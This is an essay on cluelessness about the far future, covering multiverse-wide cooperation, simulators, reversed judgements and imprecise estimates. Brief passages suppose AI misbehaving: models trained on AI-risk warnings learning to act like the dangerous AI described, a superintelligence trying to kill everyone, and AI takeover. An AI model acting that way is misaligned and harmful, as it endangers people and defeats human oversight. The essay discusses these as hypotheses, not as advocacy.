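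The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be the probability that it makes the same choice as you, whichever you make. You then expect 3q dollars from giving and 4 − 3q from taking, so giving is better if q is above 2/3.

You can't find out which decision theory is right by playing the game. If you and your copy both give and each get $3, a causal decision theorist will say that your copy would have given anyway, so you could have had $4 by not giving. Oesterheld accepts that superrationality is untestable for this reason. You could still estimate q by having thousands of pairs of similar people play. That feedback could calibrate your beliefs about how alike people's choices are, but it couldn't settle how you should act on those beliefs.

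Hofstadter tried a game like this on 20 friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One player decided by flipping a coin, and another cooperated because he didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Oesterheld infers from such cases that the decisions of people who take superrationality seriously probably don't correlate strongly with those of the average person.

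### Cooperation across universes

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to agents in other universes, and calls the result an extraordinary claim. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little of it is left in your world. You can reduce it by one more unit, or use the same resources to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another universe, someone who cares mainly about art has more than enough of it and could relieve a great deal of suffering with few resources. If the two of you reason alike, your decision to help with her aims is evidence that she helps with yours. Both of you then get more of what you want, although neither of you ever finds out that the other helped.

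The correlation with any one agent could be very weak. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect 10 million more to cooperate. In Oesterheld's simplest calculation, everyone faces the same decision and chooses alike. You should then give your own values no priority and help with whichever aims you can advance most. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure our descendants, including AI systems, reason well about such cases.

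To act on this, you need to estimate several things:

| What you need to estimate | What you could base it on | What may happen if you are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many similar reasoners exist | Cosmological theories | If there are none, you give something up for nothing. |
| What they value | Human values and theories of evolution | You promote something they don't want. |
| Which decision theory they use | Surveys and experiments with humans | They ignore your values whatever you do. |
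| How strongly their choices correlate with yours | There is no agreed method | Your cooperation is no evidence of theirs. |
| Which compromise they would aim for | Bargaining theory | Much of the possible gain goes to waste. |

No outcome in another universe can ever correct a mistake in any of these estimates.

The correlation could even be negative, so that your cooperation would be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld has a good mathematical argument that large groups can't contain much negative correlation. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always do the same. His argument implies that if a billion agents are all equally likely to cooperate, an average member's cooperation can be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among the others, but of up to a billion more. Here theory replaces observation in the way condition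 A requires. But the argument covers only the average member, and the average correlation could still be close to zero.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalises the idea. In one of its examples, two kinds of agent want different things. Each agent divides its resources between its own aims and the other kind's, and each further unit devoted to an aim achieves less than the one before. The agents adopt the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the compromise that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

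The next table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, shows how much each side gains compared with everyone pursuing only their own aims. The gain depends on how likely each side thinks it is that a given stranger belongs to the other kind.

| Chance that a stranger is of the other kind | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with their logarithm |
|---|---|---|
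| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes each agent has a billion units of resources. With square roots, the gain falls much faster than the chance, because each side expects less help from the other and also devotes less to helping it. Doubting that strangers reason superrationally has the same effect if you doubt it more for agents whose values differ from yours. So cooperation across universes might nearly double what you achieve or make almost no difference, depending on two quantities nobody can measure.

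Treutlein's model also assumes that all agents start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they learn about themselves, which he calls unrealistic for humans. He also acknowledges that when two kinds of agent cooperate, they can leave a third kind worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Someone who joins a compromise therefore also needs to know who else is in it.

The correlation may not be a fixed quantity that you can estimate before deciding. To work out what others would do if you cooperated, you have to model agents who are trying to work out the same thing about you. Treutlein thinks you therefore have to make some of your choices while forming the estimate, unlike a weather forecaster, whose reasoning doesn't affect the weather.

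Treutlein offers his model as a step towards a theory rather than as something to apply. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the field lists work from 2017 to 2025 but says the subject isn't currently a research priority for the organisation.

### Simulators

We may also be living in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Unlike the inhabitants of disconnected universes, simulators could affect us. They could also tell us about themselves, but as far as anyone knows, they haven't.

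An altruist who takes seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation would want to know why the simulators are running it. They might be studying how civilisations handle the arrival of superintelligence, reconstructing their own history or entertaining themselves. If they want to see whether we treat weaker minds well, they might reward us for doing so. If they are watching for the drama, a safe and peaceful future might lead them to switch us off. Simulators with any of these motives could have given us the same stars and laws of physics, so our observations give us little reason to favour one motive over another.

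Oesterheld describes two proposals by the writer Paul Almond, which use evidential decision theory to reach opposite advice depending on the simulators' motives. If being in a simulation is bad, a civilisation should refuse to create any, because its refusal is evidence that similar civilisations also refuse and that it is not in a simulation itself. But if simulators might be kind, and might even provide an afterlife, the civilisation should create many simulations and treat their inhabitants well, because doing so is evidence that someone is doing the same for it.

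As Oesterheld notes, the choice may also have almost no effect on the probability that we are in a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each civilisation that runs simulations creates ten simulated civilisations, and that our decision to run some raises our estimate of the share of others that do so from 10% to 11%. If we are equally likely to be any of these civilisations, simulated or not, our chance of being simulated rises from 50% to 52%. If each civilisation that runs simulations instead creates a million, our chance is 99.999% either way. We might still learn something about how kind our simulators are, but only if we are right that they reason as we do.

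### Learning from a single civilisation

We aren't completely ignorant about minds elsewhere. Scott Buresh, a player in Hofstadter's game, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. Six of the 20 players did, so introspection worked well. But Buresh was predicting members of his own species, many of whom probably shared his culture and all of whom knew Hofstadter.

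We can infer more from evolutionary theory. Oesterheld points out that nearly all agents in the multiverse presumably either evolved or descend from agents that did. Evolution often favours creatures that reciprocate, so many aliens probably care about others who can return favours. We can also be sure they care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States.

This kind of evidence is strongest for traits that evolved many times. Eyes evolved independently in many groups of animals, so a biologist can reasonably expect many aliens to see. But as far as we know, moral philosophy appeared in only one species on Earth. Many agents elsewhere may also be AI systems, whose values could differ greatly from those of the creatures that first built them.

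Oesterheld suggests studying humans who find superrationality convincing. In surveys of LessWrong users, about ten times as many rejected causal decision theory's answer to a standard test case as accepted it. The users surveyed were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Oesterheld calls this very weak evidence about values in other universes, partly because accidents of history may have strongly shaped the community's views.

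We learn little from a sample of one. Suppose you think the share of civilisations that value fairness is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and then learn that ours does. Your best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but your 95% range still runs from 16% to 99%. Surveying another billion humans won't narrow it, because they all belong to the same civilisation.

A defender of multiverse-wide cooperation could reply that we need to know only about agents who reason as we do, not civilisations in general, and that we have good evidence about how we reason. That evidence helps us predict these agents' decision theory, but not their values. In Treutlein's model, agents who are certain that everyone shares their values have nothing to gain by trading. So the more confidently we infer other agents' values from our own, the less reason we have to cooperate with them. If their values are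 very different, ours are a poor guide to what they want.

Oesterheld argues that our ignorance about other universes doesn't justify simply pursuing your own values, because you don't know how common those are in the multiverse either. Whatever you care about, similar numbers of people on Earth care about different things, so you have no reason to assume that your own values are the common ones. This is a good argument against treating your own values as the safe default, but it doesn't identify which values to promote instead.

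Treutlein also points to actions that don't require knowing anyone's values, such as making sure that future AI systems reason well about cooperation and leaving the rest to them. These systems might understand evolution and cosmology far better than we do, but they still couldn't observe a disconnected universe, and he leaves it open whether even superintelligent systems could make progress on working out what its inhabitants value. Anyone who adopts this strategy today must also predict how their work will affect the reasoning of a superintelligence that nobody has built yet.

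## Past discoveries that reversed judgements about what is good to do

Nobody has a record of improving the far future, so nobody can meet condition B directly. But people have long tried to do good on the largest scale they could think of, and DiGiovanni believes their record counts against trusting our judgement now. They have often discovered sign-reversing considerations, which make an action that looked good overall look bad, or the reverse. They have also found new scales of consequence that seemed to outweigh everything they had considered before. He infers that we probably have more such discoveries to make.

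He calls this a pessimistic induction. Philosophers of science use that name for a similar argument, that because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, today's probably are too.

### The medieval altruist

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are the ones that are best for the far future. They raise a problem for their own view by imagining people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future, but who would probably never have thought of speeding up the scientific and industrial revolutions. These people might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence, and our own best ideas for improving the far future may be just as misguided.

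Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why this doesn't undermine their method:

- A choice can be rational given what you know, even if you would choose differently if you knew more.
- You can add "everything I haven't thought of" to your list of possibilities and take it into account like the others.
- Even if the best option hasn't occurred to you, you can still compare the ones that have.

The medieval altruist misjudged the option he chose as well as overlooking a better one, so the third reason is not enough. The first reason can show that he was rational but not that he was accurate, since a perfectly reasonable altruist could still have paid for a crusade. To use the second, he would have needed some idea of how good or bad the unknown possibilities were, and he had no basis for one. Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness should affect the numbers people use, and think their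 own numbers already allow for it.

The modern judgement of the medieval altruist may also be wrong. Science and industry made people much richer and healthier, but they also led to nuclear weapons, factory farming and AI. If AI ends in disaster, it might have been better for science to develop more slowly. And if DiGiovanni is right that we can't judge large-scale consequences, we can't be sure that the altruist was wrong. Cases like this show that people change their minds, but not that their new judgement is right. That is enough for DiGiovanni's argument, because a judgement that keeps changing as people learn more is a poor guide.

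### Warnings about AI

In the 2000s a few people, most prominently the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, began warning that AI more capable than humans might destroy humanity. Hardly anyone was working on the problem, so spreading the warning seemed clearly good.

Some people who took these ideas seriously then decided to build the technology themselves. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's organisation. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google built the technology first. In 2021 some OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left to found Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

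Some people who worry about AI now suspect that early warnings about its dangers backfired. Suppose, for illustration, that the warnings led 10 talented people to work on safety and 30 to work on making AI more capable. The warnings then reduced the risk only if each safety researcher lowered it more than three times as much as each of the others raised it. DiGiovanni adds that language models are trained on text that includes these warnings, and might learn to behave like the dangerous AI described there.

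The founders' statements are good evidence that the warnings influenced them, although Altman may have been teasing a critic. It is much harder to know what would have happened without the warnings. Google set up a large research group on neural networks in 2011, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. AI would probably have advanced quickly anyway, though perhaps a few years later.

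The warnings also helped create the field of AI safety, and some of its work has had both kinds of effect. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made models better at doing what people want, which helped OpenAI turn them into a very popular product.

Even if we knew that the warnings had brought powerful AI forward by two years, we would still have to decide whether that was bad. Most people who worry about AI think so, but others argue that faster progress could reduce the total risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. So the warnings have gone from seeming clearly good to being hard to judge, and only some people would now call them bad.

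This case bears on what Greaves and MacAskill recommend. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. They say it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. The history of the early warnings doesn't refute their view, but it makes that pessimism easier to understand.

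### Clever animals and small animals

Campaigners often try to persuade people to eat less meat by telling them that farm animals are intelligent. DiGiovanni says this probably increases suffering if people often replace the more intelligent animals in their diet with a larger number of smaller ones.

According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Small animal replacement problem* (2018), a chicken provides about 5 pounds of meat and a cow about 750, so replacing 750 pounds of beef with chicken spares one cow but means eating 150 chickens. If you count animals, giving up beef does more harm than good when you replace even 1% of it with chicken. Chickens on factory farms also live in much worse conditions than cows.

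Counting animals exaggerates the difference, because a chicken raised for meat lives about seven weeks and a beef cow about a year and a half. A pound of chicken takes about ten days of an animal's life, and a pound of beef less than one. If a day on a farm is equally bad for both, you could still replace only about 7% of the beef with chicken before doing more harm than good.

So the argument works if people switch to smaller animals, but Charity Entrepreneurship gives no data on how many do. It also discusses people who give up red meat, not campaigns about animals' intelligence. Americans eat less beef and much more chicken than they did in the 1970s, but cheaper chicken and health advice are more likely causes than campaigns about cows.

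These campaigns may not change diets much. Giving What We Can's *Reducing consumption of animal products* describes some evidence that leaflets and online adverts aren't very effective, while pledges and education look more promising. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on farm animals, says advocacy for them has a mixed record. A campaign that barely affects what people eat can't cause or prevent much suffering through their diets.

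There is no good evidence that campaigns about intelligence have increased suffering, but the discovery changed the advice. Charity Entrepreneurship recommends giving up chicken, fish and eggs before red meat, and suggests that activists campaign for companies to treat birds and fish better.

### Widening scales

According to a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, factory farms hold about 6 billion mammals, 28 billion birds and 115 billion fish at any one time, and people catch one to three trillion wild fish every year. An altruist who worries first about cows, then chickens, then fish finds more animals at each step.

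DiGiovanni describes a longer series of discoveries that he thinks is typical of effective altruists. They start with global poverty, then notice that farm animals outnumber humans, that wild animals outnumber farm animals, and that future beings may outnumber everyone alive today. Some then come across the idea of multiverse-wide cooperation. At each step, effects they had ignored seem to matter more than all the effects they had considered.

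Discovering consequences on a new scale doesn't always reverse a judgement. If you save a child's life and later start to care about farm animals, you will change your mind about the rescue only if you think the animals the child goes on to eat will suffer more than the child gains. Judgements can also reverse more than once. Altruists who care mainly about preventing suffering had reason to think preventing human extinction was bad, because a larger future could contain more suffering. But on some views of multiverse-wide cooperation, preventing extinction reduces suffering after all.

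In a discussion of DiGiovanni's essays, a commenter described donations to a charity for farmed shrimp as robustly good in expectation. The charity's main achievement is getting farms to stun shrimp electrically. Some months later, the commenter wrote that he no longer knew whether this increases or decreases welfare, because it might affect the number of tiny animals living in soil.

A discovery can reverse a judgement even if it only makes a benefit smaller. Suppose you work on a project that you think is worth 10, and this discourages someone else from doing one worth 9. You seem to have added 1. If your project turns out to be worth only 8, you have made things worse by 1, even though both projects are good.

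### What the induction predicts

DiGiovanni's sample has about a dozen cases, mostly recent and from the small effective altruism community. He chose them because a new consideration seemed to reverse a judgement or greatly change what mattered. The induction predicts that we are unaware of other, equally important considerations, some of which would reverse our present judgements.

How much this should worry us depends on how many discoveries remain and how often each one reverses a judgement. Suppose that each has the same chance of reversing your view of some action, independently of the others, and that your view will be correct once you have made them all. This table shows the chance that your view today is correct:

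| Chance that each discovery reverses your view | 1 discovery left | 3 discoveries left | 10 discoveries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 55% |
| 20% | 80% | 61% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 53% | just over 50% |

Even if each discovery is unlikely to reverse a judgement, many discoveries together can make that judgement little better than a coin flip. But as long as each one has less than a 50% chance of reversing it, the judgement remains slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, it is still worth acting on. So this simple version of the induction supports very low confidence, but not DiGiovanni's conclusion that we have no reason to prefer either action. To reach that conclusion, he also needs to claim that we can't estimate these chances, or that we can't rule out that our judgements are systematically wrong.

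### Are the reversals typical?

DiGiovanni's list of reversed judgements leaves out the ones that held up, so it doesn't show how often judgements are reversed. If people made 15 judgements about large-scale consequences and 12 were reversed, the next one probably will be too, but if they made 1,000 and 12 were reversed, it probably won't be.

The researcher Brian Tomasik suggests that some past judgements about what is good to do may have held up. He imagines an altruist in 1800 who promotes world peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate, and thinks this person would have chosen well. DiGiovanni replies that the far future may depend on unfamiliar kinds of mechanisms. If so, past successes and past reversals are both weaker evidence about how well our judgements will hold up in the far future.

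Arguments that some good action will backfire are also easy to think of. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that an early nuclear war with weaker weapons might have frightened humanity into preventing a more destructive one later. Hardly anyone has concluded that preventing such a war would be a mistake. A fair test would count only arguments that changed the minds of people who had considered them carefully.

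One way to get a less biased sample is to check what became of every recommendation in an old document. Greaves and MacAskill discuss three causes that individuals could support: asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety. Critics have found a way for each to backfire. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth, research on dangerous viruses could cause the pandemic it was meant to prevent, and safety research can speed up AI. But most people who supported these causes still do. Three cases are weak evidence, and five years may be too short for judgements to reverse, but these cases fit the view that every judgement is open to dispute better than the view that most judgements reverse.

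DiGiovanni's defenders can accept this. He needs only enough evidence of undiscovered considerations to make it unclear how they would affect the balance, even if most judgements don't reverse.

### Are discoveries running out?

One reader of DiGiovanni's essays said he hadn't come across a strange new picture of the world in years, so he didn't feel that many more remained to be found. You could test this with a method that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed. Twenty people who have never discussed the subject would each list five important considerations. If only 5 of the 100 entries appear on just one list, there is roughly a 5% chance that the next entry from a new person will be one nobody has mentioned. If 60 of the 100 appear on just one list, the chance is roughly 60%.

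This would be worth trying, but people who think about the far future mostly read the same authors, so their lists would overlap even if many considerations were still undiscovered. The method also can't detect considerations that nobody can yet understand. If you had asked 20 medieval monks, their lists might have overlapped almost completely, but none would have mentioned the industrial revolution.

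The discoveries are not clearly getting smaller either, since each step on DiGiovanni's journey involves more beings than the last. Physics may limit this growth within the region we can reach, but we could still make important discoveries about how our actions affect that region.

These reversals also give some reason for hope, because people found their mistakes and can correct them. Charity Entrepreneurship's advice on meat is probably better than the advice it replaced, and people who warn about AI can now take more care not to inspire its builders. But people noticed the problem with the AI warnings partly because they could watch the companies being founded. No one can observe the far future that way, and if AI locks in important features of it within ten years, people may have to act before they find the next mistake.

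Even steadily correcting errors wouldn't show how many remain. DiGiovanni proposes testing whether a method does well even in fields with frequent upheavals. Altruists would have more reason to trust a method that did.

### Which considerations people notice

The considerations people have discovered may be a biased sample of all considerations. Suppose there are 50 reasons to think an action is good and 50 equally strong reasons to think it is bad. If you notice 20% of the reasons in favour and 10% of the reasons against, you will know of ten in favour and five against. The action will look clearly good, although the full list is evenly balanced.

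Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, note that people reason almost correctly when someone gives them the possible explanations, but make systematic errors when they have to generate their own. The researchers propose that people consider a random sample of explanations instead of all of them. A large enough sample would give the right answer, but in a small one, an explanation that never comes to mind gets no weight, however plausible it is.

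Altruists' samples also depend on what they find interesting, whom they talk to and which ideas their community's founders happened to have. These influences may bias the samples in opposite directions. Someone who has spent ten years on a cause has little incentive to look for ways it could backfire. But a surprising argument that a popular cause backfires is more fun to write and read than another argument that it works, so people may find and share too many reversals. That would also make DiGiovanni's list longer than it should be.

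Nobody knows what share of each kind of consideration people notice, so people cannot correct for the ones they miss as astronomers can correct for the asteroids a survey misses. An altruist may know that she tends to overlook the harms of her own work and that she enjoys clever arguments against it, but she cannot measure which tendency has affected her list of considerations more.

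## What follows for estimating the effects of actions

An altruist who can't measure the bias in her list of considerations still has to decide what to support. Suppose she is thinking of campaigning for an AI regulation, and measures its effects in units of value relative to doing nothing. She estimates that the regulation would do between 0.1 and 0.3 units of good, mainly by giving safety researchers more time, and between 0.05 and 0.4 units of harm, mainly by letting careless developers take the lead. Its net value is then between −0.3 (the least good with the most harm) and +0.25 (the most good with the least harm).

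If her intuitions about such effects are poorly calibrated, she can respond in three main ways:

- **Keep a precise best guess.** The midpoints of her ranges are 0.2 for the good and 0.225 for the harm, so her best guess is −0.025 and she narrowly opposes the regulation. If someone improved it by 0.03, she would support it.
- **Use an imprecise estimate.** She treats the whole range from −0.3 to +0.25 as her answer, because she has no evidence that singles out a number within it. She can't say whether the regulation does more good than harm.
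- **Set aside the effects she can't judge.** Suppose she trusts her estimates only for the next ten years, which account for 0.04 to 0.06 of the good and 0.02 to 0.03 of the harm. If she ignores everything later, the regulation is worth between +0.01 and +0.04, so she supports it.

The same figures lead her to oppose the regulation, reach no verdict or support it, depending on the method.

She may be able to narrow the range by working out how the good and the harm are connected. The range from −0.3 to +0.25 allows any amount of good to occur with any amount of harm. But perhaps both depend on how many companies obey, so that more good comes with more harm. The range would then shrink to between −0.1 and +0.05, though she still wouldn't know whether the regulation helps.

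### From poor calibration to imprecision

To reach his conclusion from poor calibration, DiGiovanni has to show that people with poorly calibrated intuitions should use imprecise estimates, and that people with sufficiently imprecise estimates can't compare actions. You can accept his argument for using imprecise estimates but reject his argument that they prevent us from comparing actions.

A poorly calibrated forecaster can correct her estimates without making them less precise, but she needs a track record to do so. If she finds that only 60% of her 90% predictions come true, she can say 60% in future. An altruist has no record of predicting the far future, so she doesn't know how large her errors are or in which direction they go. This ignorance is a better argument for imprecise estimates than poor calibration is.

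The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks she should pick a number anyway. He imagines someone forced at gunpoint to name a particular minute, who finds this absurd and uncomfortable but should still choose as well as they can. DiGiovanni replies that he objects to the arbitrariness of the choice, not the discomfort. In the example, putting the greatest possible harm at 0.3 instead of 0.4 changes the best guess from −0.025 to +0.025, which favours campaigning for the regulation. If neither figure has better support, an arbitrary choice between them determines whether to campaign.

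Soares is right that everyone has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice, but having to choose doesn't give you evidence about the consequences. The person forced at gunpoint to name a minute will name one, but the threat doesn't help them know which minute is right.

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise estimates because they think people who use them make better decisions and predictions. DiGiovanni answers that comparing two methods requires averaging their results over a set of decisions, which somebody has to choose. Precise estimates may well do better on elections and wars, but he and his critics disagree about whether the far future is similar enough to those cases. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise estimates, similarly argues that forecasting records in geopolitics don't settle how precise our probabilities should be, and that they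 are an even weaker guide in unfamiliar domains.

This is a good reply, but it only weakens the evidence for precision and doesn't support imprecision. The endpoints of an imprecise estimate are also arbitrary, since there is no clear reason to start the range at −0.3 rather than −0.28. The best defence of the range is that its arbitrariness often matters less. Moving either endpoint by 0.1 still leaves the altruist unable to say whether the regulation helps, whereas changing one precise estimate by that much reversed her best guess.

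Greaves and MacAskill see unawareness as no more of a problem for precise estimates than ordinary uncertainty. In both cases you lack information about what will happen, and you weigh the possibilities as well as you can. DiGiovanni sees an important difference, because someone betting on a die can say exactly what each outcome would be, while an altruist considering "AI takes over" can't, so she has no precise outcome to value.

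West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests treating unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. You may know all the relevant facts but not have worked out what they imply. On this model, you can estimate how much you are missing and keep thinking until the problem is small enough. The model naturally describes a chess player, who can see the whole board, but it is less useful for the far future, where we also lack many of the relevant facts.

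### From imprecision to incomparability

Suppose the altruist accepts the range from −0.3 to +0.25. Improving the regulation by 0.01 changes the range to −0.29 to +0.26, and she still can't say whether the regulation is better than doing nothing. The two options are therefore incomparable rather than equally good, because if they were equally good, any improvement to the regulation would make it the better option.

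Two options can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. The original and improved regulations have almost the same range, but she can be sure that the improved one is better because it is 0.01 better on every estimate she considers reasonable. Philosophers call the principle behind this the maximality rule. In the version DiGiovanni uses, you have an impartial reason to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate you consider reasonable.

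Mogensen (2019) had already argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that many of the priorities effective altruists recommend seem to conflict with this rule, because the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to judge.

DiGiovanni goes further. He thinks we are unaware of so much that, for any two actions, either could have the better effects. He therefore concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to choose the regulation over doing nothing, or the reverse. We may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

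An altruist who accepts imprecision doesn't have to accept the maximality rule. She could instead compare worst cases, which are −0.3 for the regulation and 0 for doing nothing, and decide against the campaign. This rule always gives her an answer, but it is so cautious that she would make the same decision even if the regulation's best case were a thousand units of good.

**Degrees of betterness.** Magnus Vinding objects that the maximality rule makes too much depend on a single estimate. Suppose the altruist thought the regulation would do at most 0.09 units of harm. Its net value would be at least +0.01, so she would have a clear reason to support it. If she raised the maximum harm to 0.11, the net value could be as low as −0.01, and she would have no impartial reason either way, although her view of the regulation had hardly changed.

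In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. His simplest measure applies to ranges that include both benefit and harm:

**degree of betterness = (lowest value + highest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)**

The result runs from −1 (clearly worse than doing nothing) to +1 (clearly better). This is how it compares with the other methods:

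| Version of the example | Best guess | Range | Vinding's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original regulation | −0.025 | −0.3 to +0.25 | −0.09 |
| Improved by 0.01 | −0.015 | −0.29 to +0.26 | −0.05 |
| Improved by 0.03 | +0.005 | −0.27 to +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Greatest harm is 0.3, not 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.2 to +0.25 | +0.11 |

Vinding's measure gives some weight to small improvements. It is most persuasive in lopsided cases. If an action will at worst add a nanosecond of torture and at best prevent a million years of it, the measure is almost exactly +1, whereas the maximality rule doesn't settle whether to take it.

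Because the regulation is not a lopsided case, changing one doubtful endpoint reverses the verdict, just as it reversed the best guess (see the last row of the table). DiGiovanni raised this problem in the comments on Vinding's essay, writing that he sees no reason to think the upside of a typical action is larger or smaller than the downside. Vinding accepts that it may be impossible to say which option is better when the measure is close to zero, but expects this to happen much less often than under the maximality rule.

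Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, raised a more technical objection. In the version of the measure that compares two actions, adding the same background event to both can reverse their ranking, even though the event favours neither. Vinding doubts that this is a defect, and points out that his case for degrees doesn't depend on this formula.

Vinding thinks the best-supported actions are doing research that improves our estimates and building up money and skilled people for later use. DiGiovanni replies that these actions also have large side effects that nobody can judge. Their disagreement is about the actions themselves, so a better formula won't resolve it.

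Aldred and Tremlett report that Elliott Thornley won first prize. He accepted most of DiGiovanni's framework but argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose you can fund one of three programmes. The first saves 60 people if some claim is true, the second saves 60 if it is false, and the third saves one person for certain. You have no idea how likely the claim is. The third programme is never the best, but you can't say that either of the others is better, because each might save nobody.

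Flipping a fair coin to choose between the first two actions saves 30 people on average, however likely the claim is, so it is better than saving one person on every reasonable estimate. Thornley shows that, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't the best on any of your estimates, some lottery over the alternatives, like the coin flip, is better than it on all of them. He recommends choosing an action that is the best on at least one estimate.

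This refutes the claim that we can never compare two options, provided that some available action really is never the best. But it gives altruists little guidance. Clifton points out that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and push for a pause. Thornley's rule permits both staying and leaving. Clifton also doubts that people can tell in practice which actions are never the best.

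### Do intuitions only need to beat chance?

Lewis thinks an altruist needs much less than a precise estimate to choose between actions. She should follow her sense of which action is better if it is right even slightly more often than a coin flip. He thinks it probably is, because forecasters have beaten chance on hard geopolitical questions and he sees judging actions as a similar task.

Suppose someone's intuition is right 55% of the time, and a correct choice does 1 unit of good while a mistake does 1 unit of harm. Following that intuition is then worth 0.1 units on average. But if a mistake does 1.5 units of harm, following it is worth −0.125 units, so the person also needs to know that their mistakes don't do much more harm than their correct choices do good.

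DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences tend to be right. Forecasting records are weak evidence for trusting such intuitions. Possible biases in which considerations occur to us, and explicit models that point in various directions, count against trusting them. He thinks it's unclear how to weigh all this up, and any hunch the altruist has about how to do so is further evidence she has to weigh.

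There are clear reasons why a person's intuitions might be useless, but useless intuitions are still right half the time. DiGiovanni's reply might therefore work only if they are worse than a coin flip. For example, if policies that help people alive today usually harm later generations, someone who notices only the effects on people alive today would be wrong more often than not. But nobody has shown that intuitions generally fail in this way.

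Someone who uses precise estimates might start by thinking that her intuitions are as likely to be worse than chance as better. Any favourable evidence, however weak, would then raise her estimate above 50%, and Lewis would be right. Someone who uses imprecise estimates might start with a range of 40% to 60%, and weak evidence might move it to 41% to 61%, which still includes values below 50%. So Lewis's objection works against someone who still uses precise estimates, but it gives no independent reason to use them.

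### Do unknown effects cancel out?

If you delay a driver by a few seconds, you may change who meets whom, which children they have, and eventually the whole population of the world. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks you can ignore such effects and concentrate on what you can estimate, because they are as likely to do unexpected good as unexpected harm. Soares says something similar about surprises in general. If he has no idea what they will be, they make him less sure what he will believe later, but they don't change what he believes now.

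This argument is convincing in the driver's case, because for every story in which the delay leads to a tyrant's birth, there is an equally plausible one in which it prevents one. But a regulation that changes which companies lead in AI has systematic effects, and we have particular reasons to expect some to be good and others bad. We have no reason to think these balance exactly.

DiGiovanni adds that the balance would not hold once the altruist discovered a new effect. Suppose she assumes that the unknown effects of her regulation add up to zero, and then learns of a new way it could backfire. This should probably change her view of what else she has missed, but it is unclear by how much. She may have reason to expect more harms of the same kind, or she may just have been unlucky in the order in which she thought of things.

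Soares could answer that he can start at zero and revise his estimate when he discovers something. That is true, and nothing is wrong with expecting zero before you have learned anything. But altruists have already made many discoveries that point in different directions, so they now have to say how much those discoveries should change their estimates. Someone who uses precise estimates will pick a figure, and DiGiovanni will call it arbitrary.

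Even if all the effects the altruist hasn't thought of cancelled out, the range for the regulation would still be −0.3 to +0.25, because it comes entirely from the ones they have.

### Where do ordinary decisions end?

Richard Ngo objected that we lack precise models of everyday decisions too. DiGiovanni answered that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. Buhler (2026) uses a short story, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, to look for the point where this happens. A train stops at a series of decisions, each less clear than the last. Passengers try to get off as late as they can before it crosses into a country where people's preferences about the impartial good are no better justified than the opposite ones.

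In the first case, you have to decide whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. (Readers who doubt that extinction is bad can substitute another outcome.) In the second, you can stop a superintelligence from trying to kill everyone. The benefit of stopping it is less certain, because the attempt might have failed and made the survivors much more careful. Buhler compares this to preventing small forest fires, which can make later ones worse. In later cases the attackers are less likely to succeed, so this effect matters more. When you ask the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, you also have to consider whether you are distracting it from AI or alarming its rivals.

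The cautious passenger in Buhler's story gets off well before the first decision that anyone really faces, but she can't say exactly where the border is. That alone doesn't show she's wrong, since we can know that three grains are too few to make a heap without knowing exactly how many it takes. The story is most useful for showing how much DiGiovanni has to defend. If we can compare options in the imaginary cases, he needs a reason why no pair of real actions, out of the millions available, can be compared too.

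A commenter on the story suggested that the early cases are clear because we know the consequences in advance. If the button were merely labelled "guaranteed catastrophe" and you had to decide whether to believe the label, the case would be much less clear. Real actions don't come with reliable descriptions of their effects on the far future. This gives us reason to expect few clear cases among real decisions, but it doesn't prove there are none.

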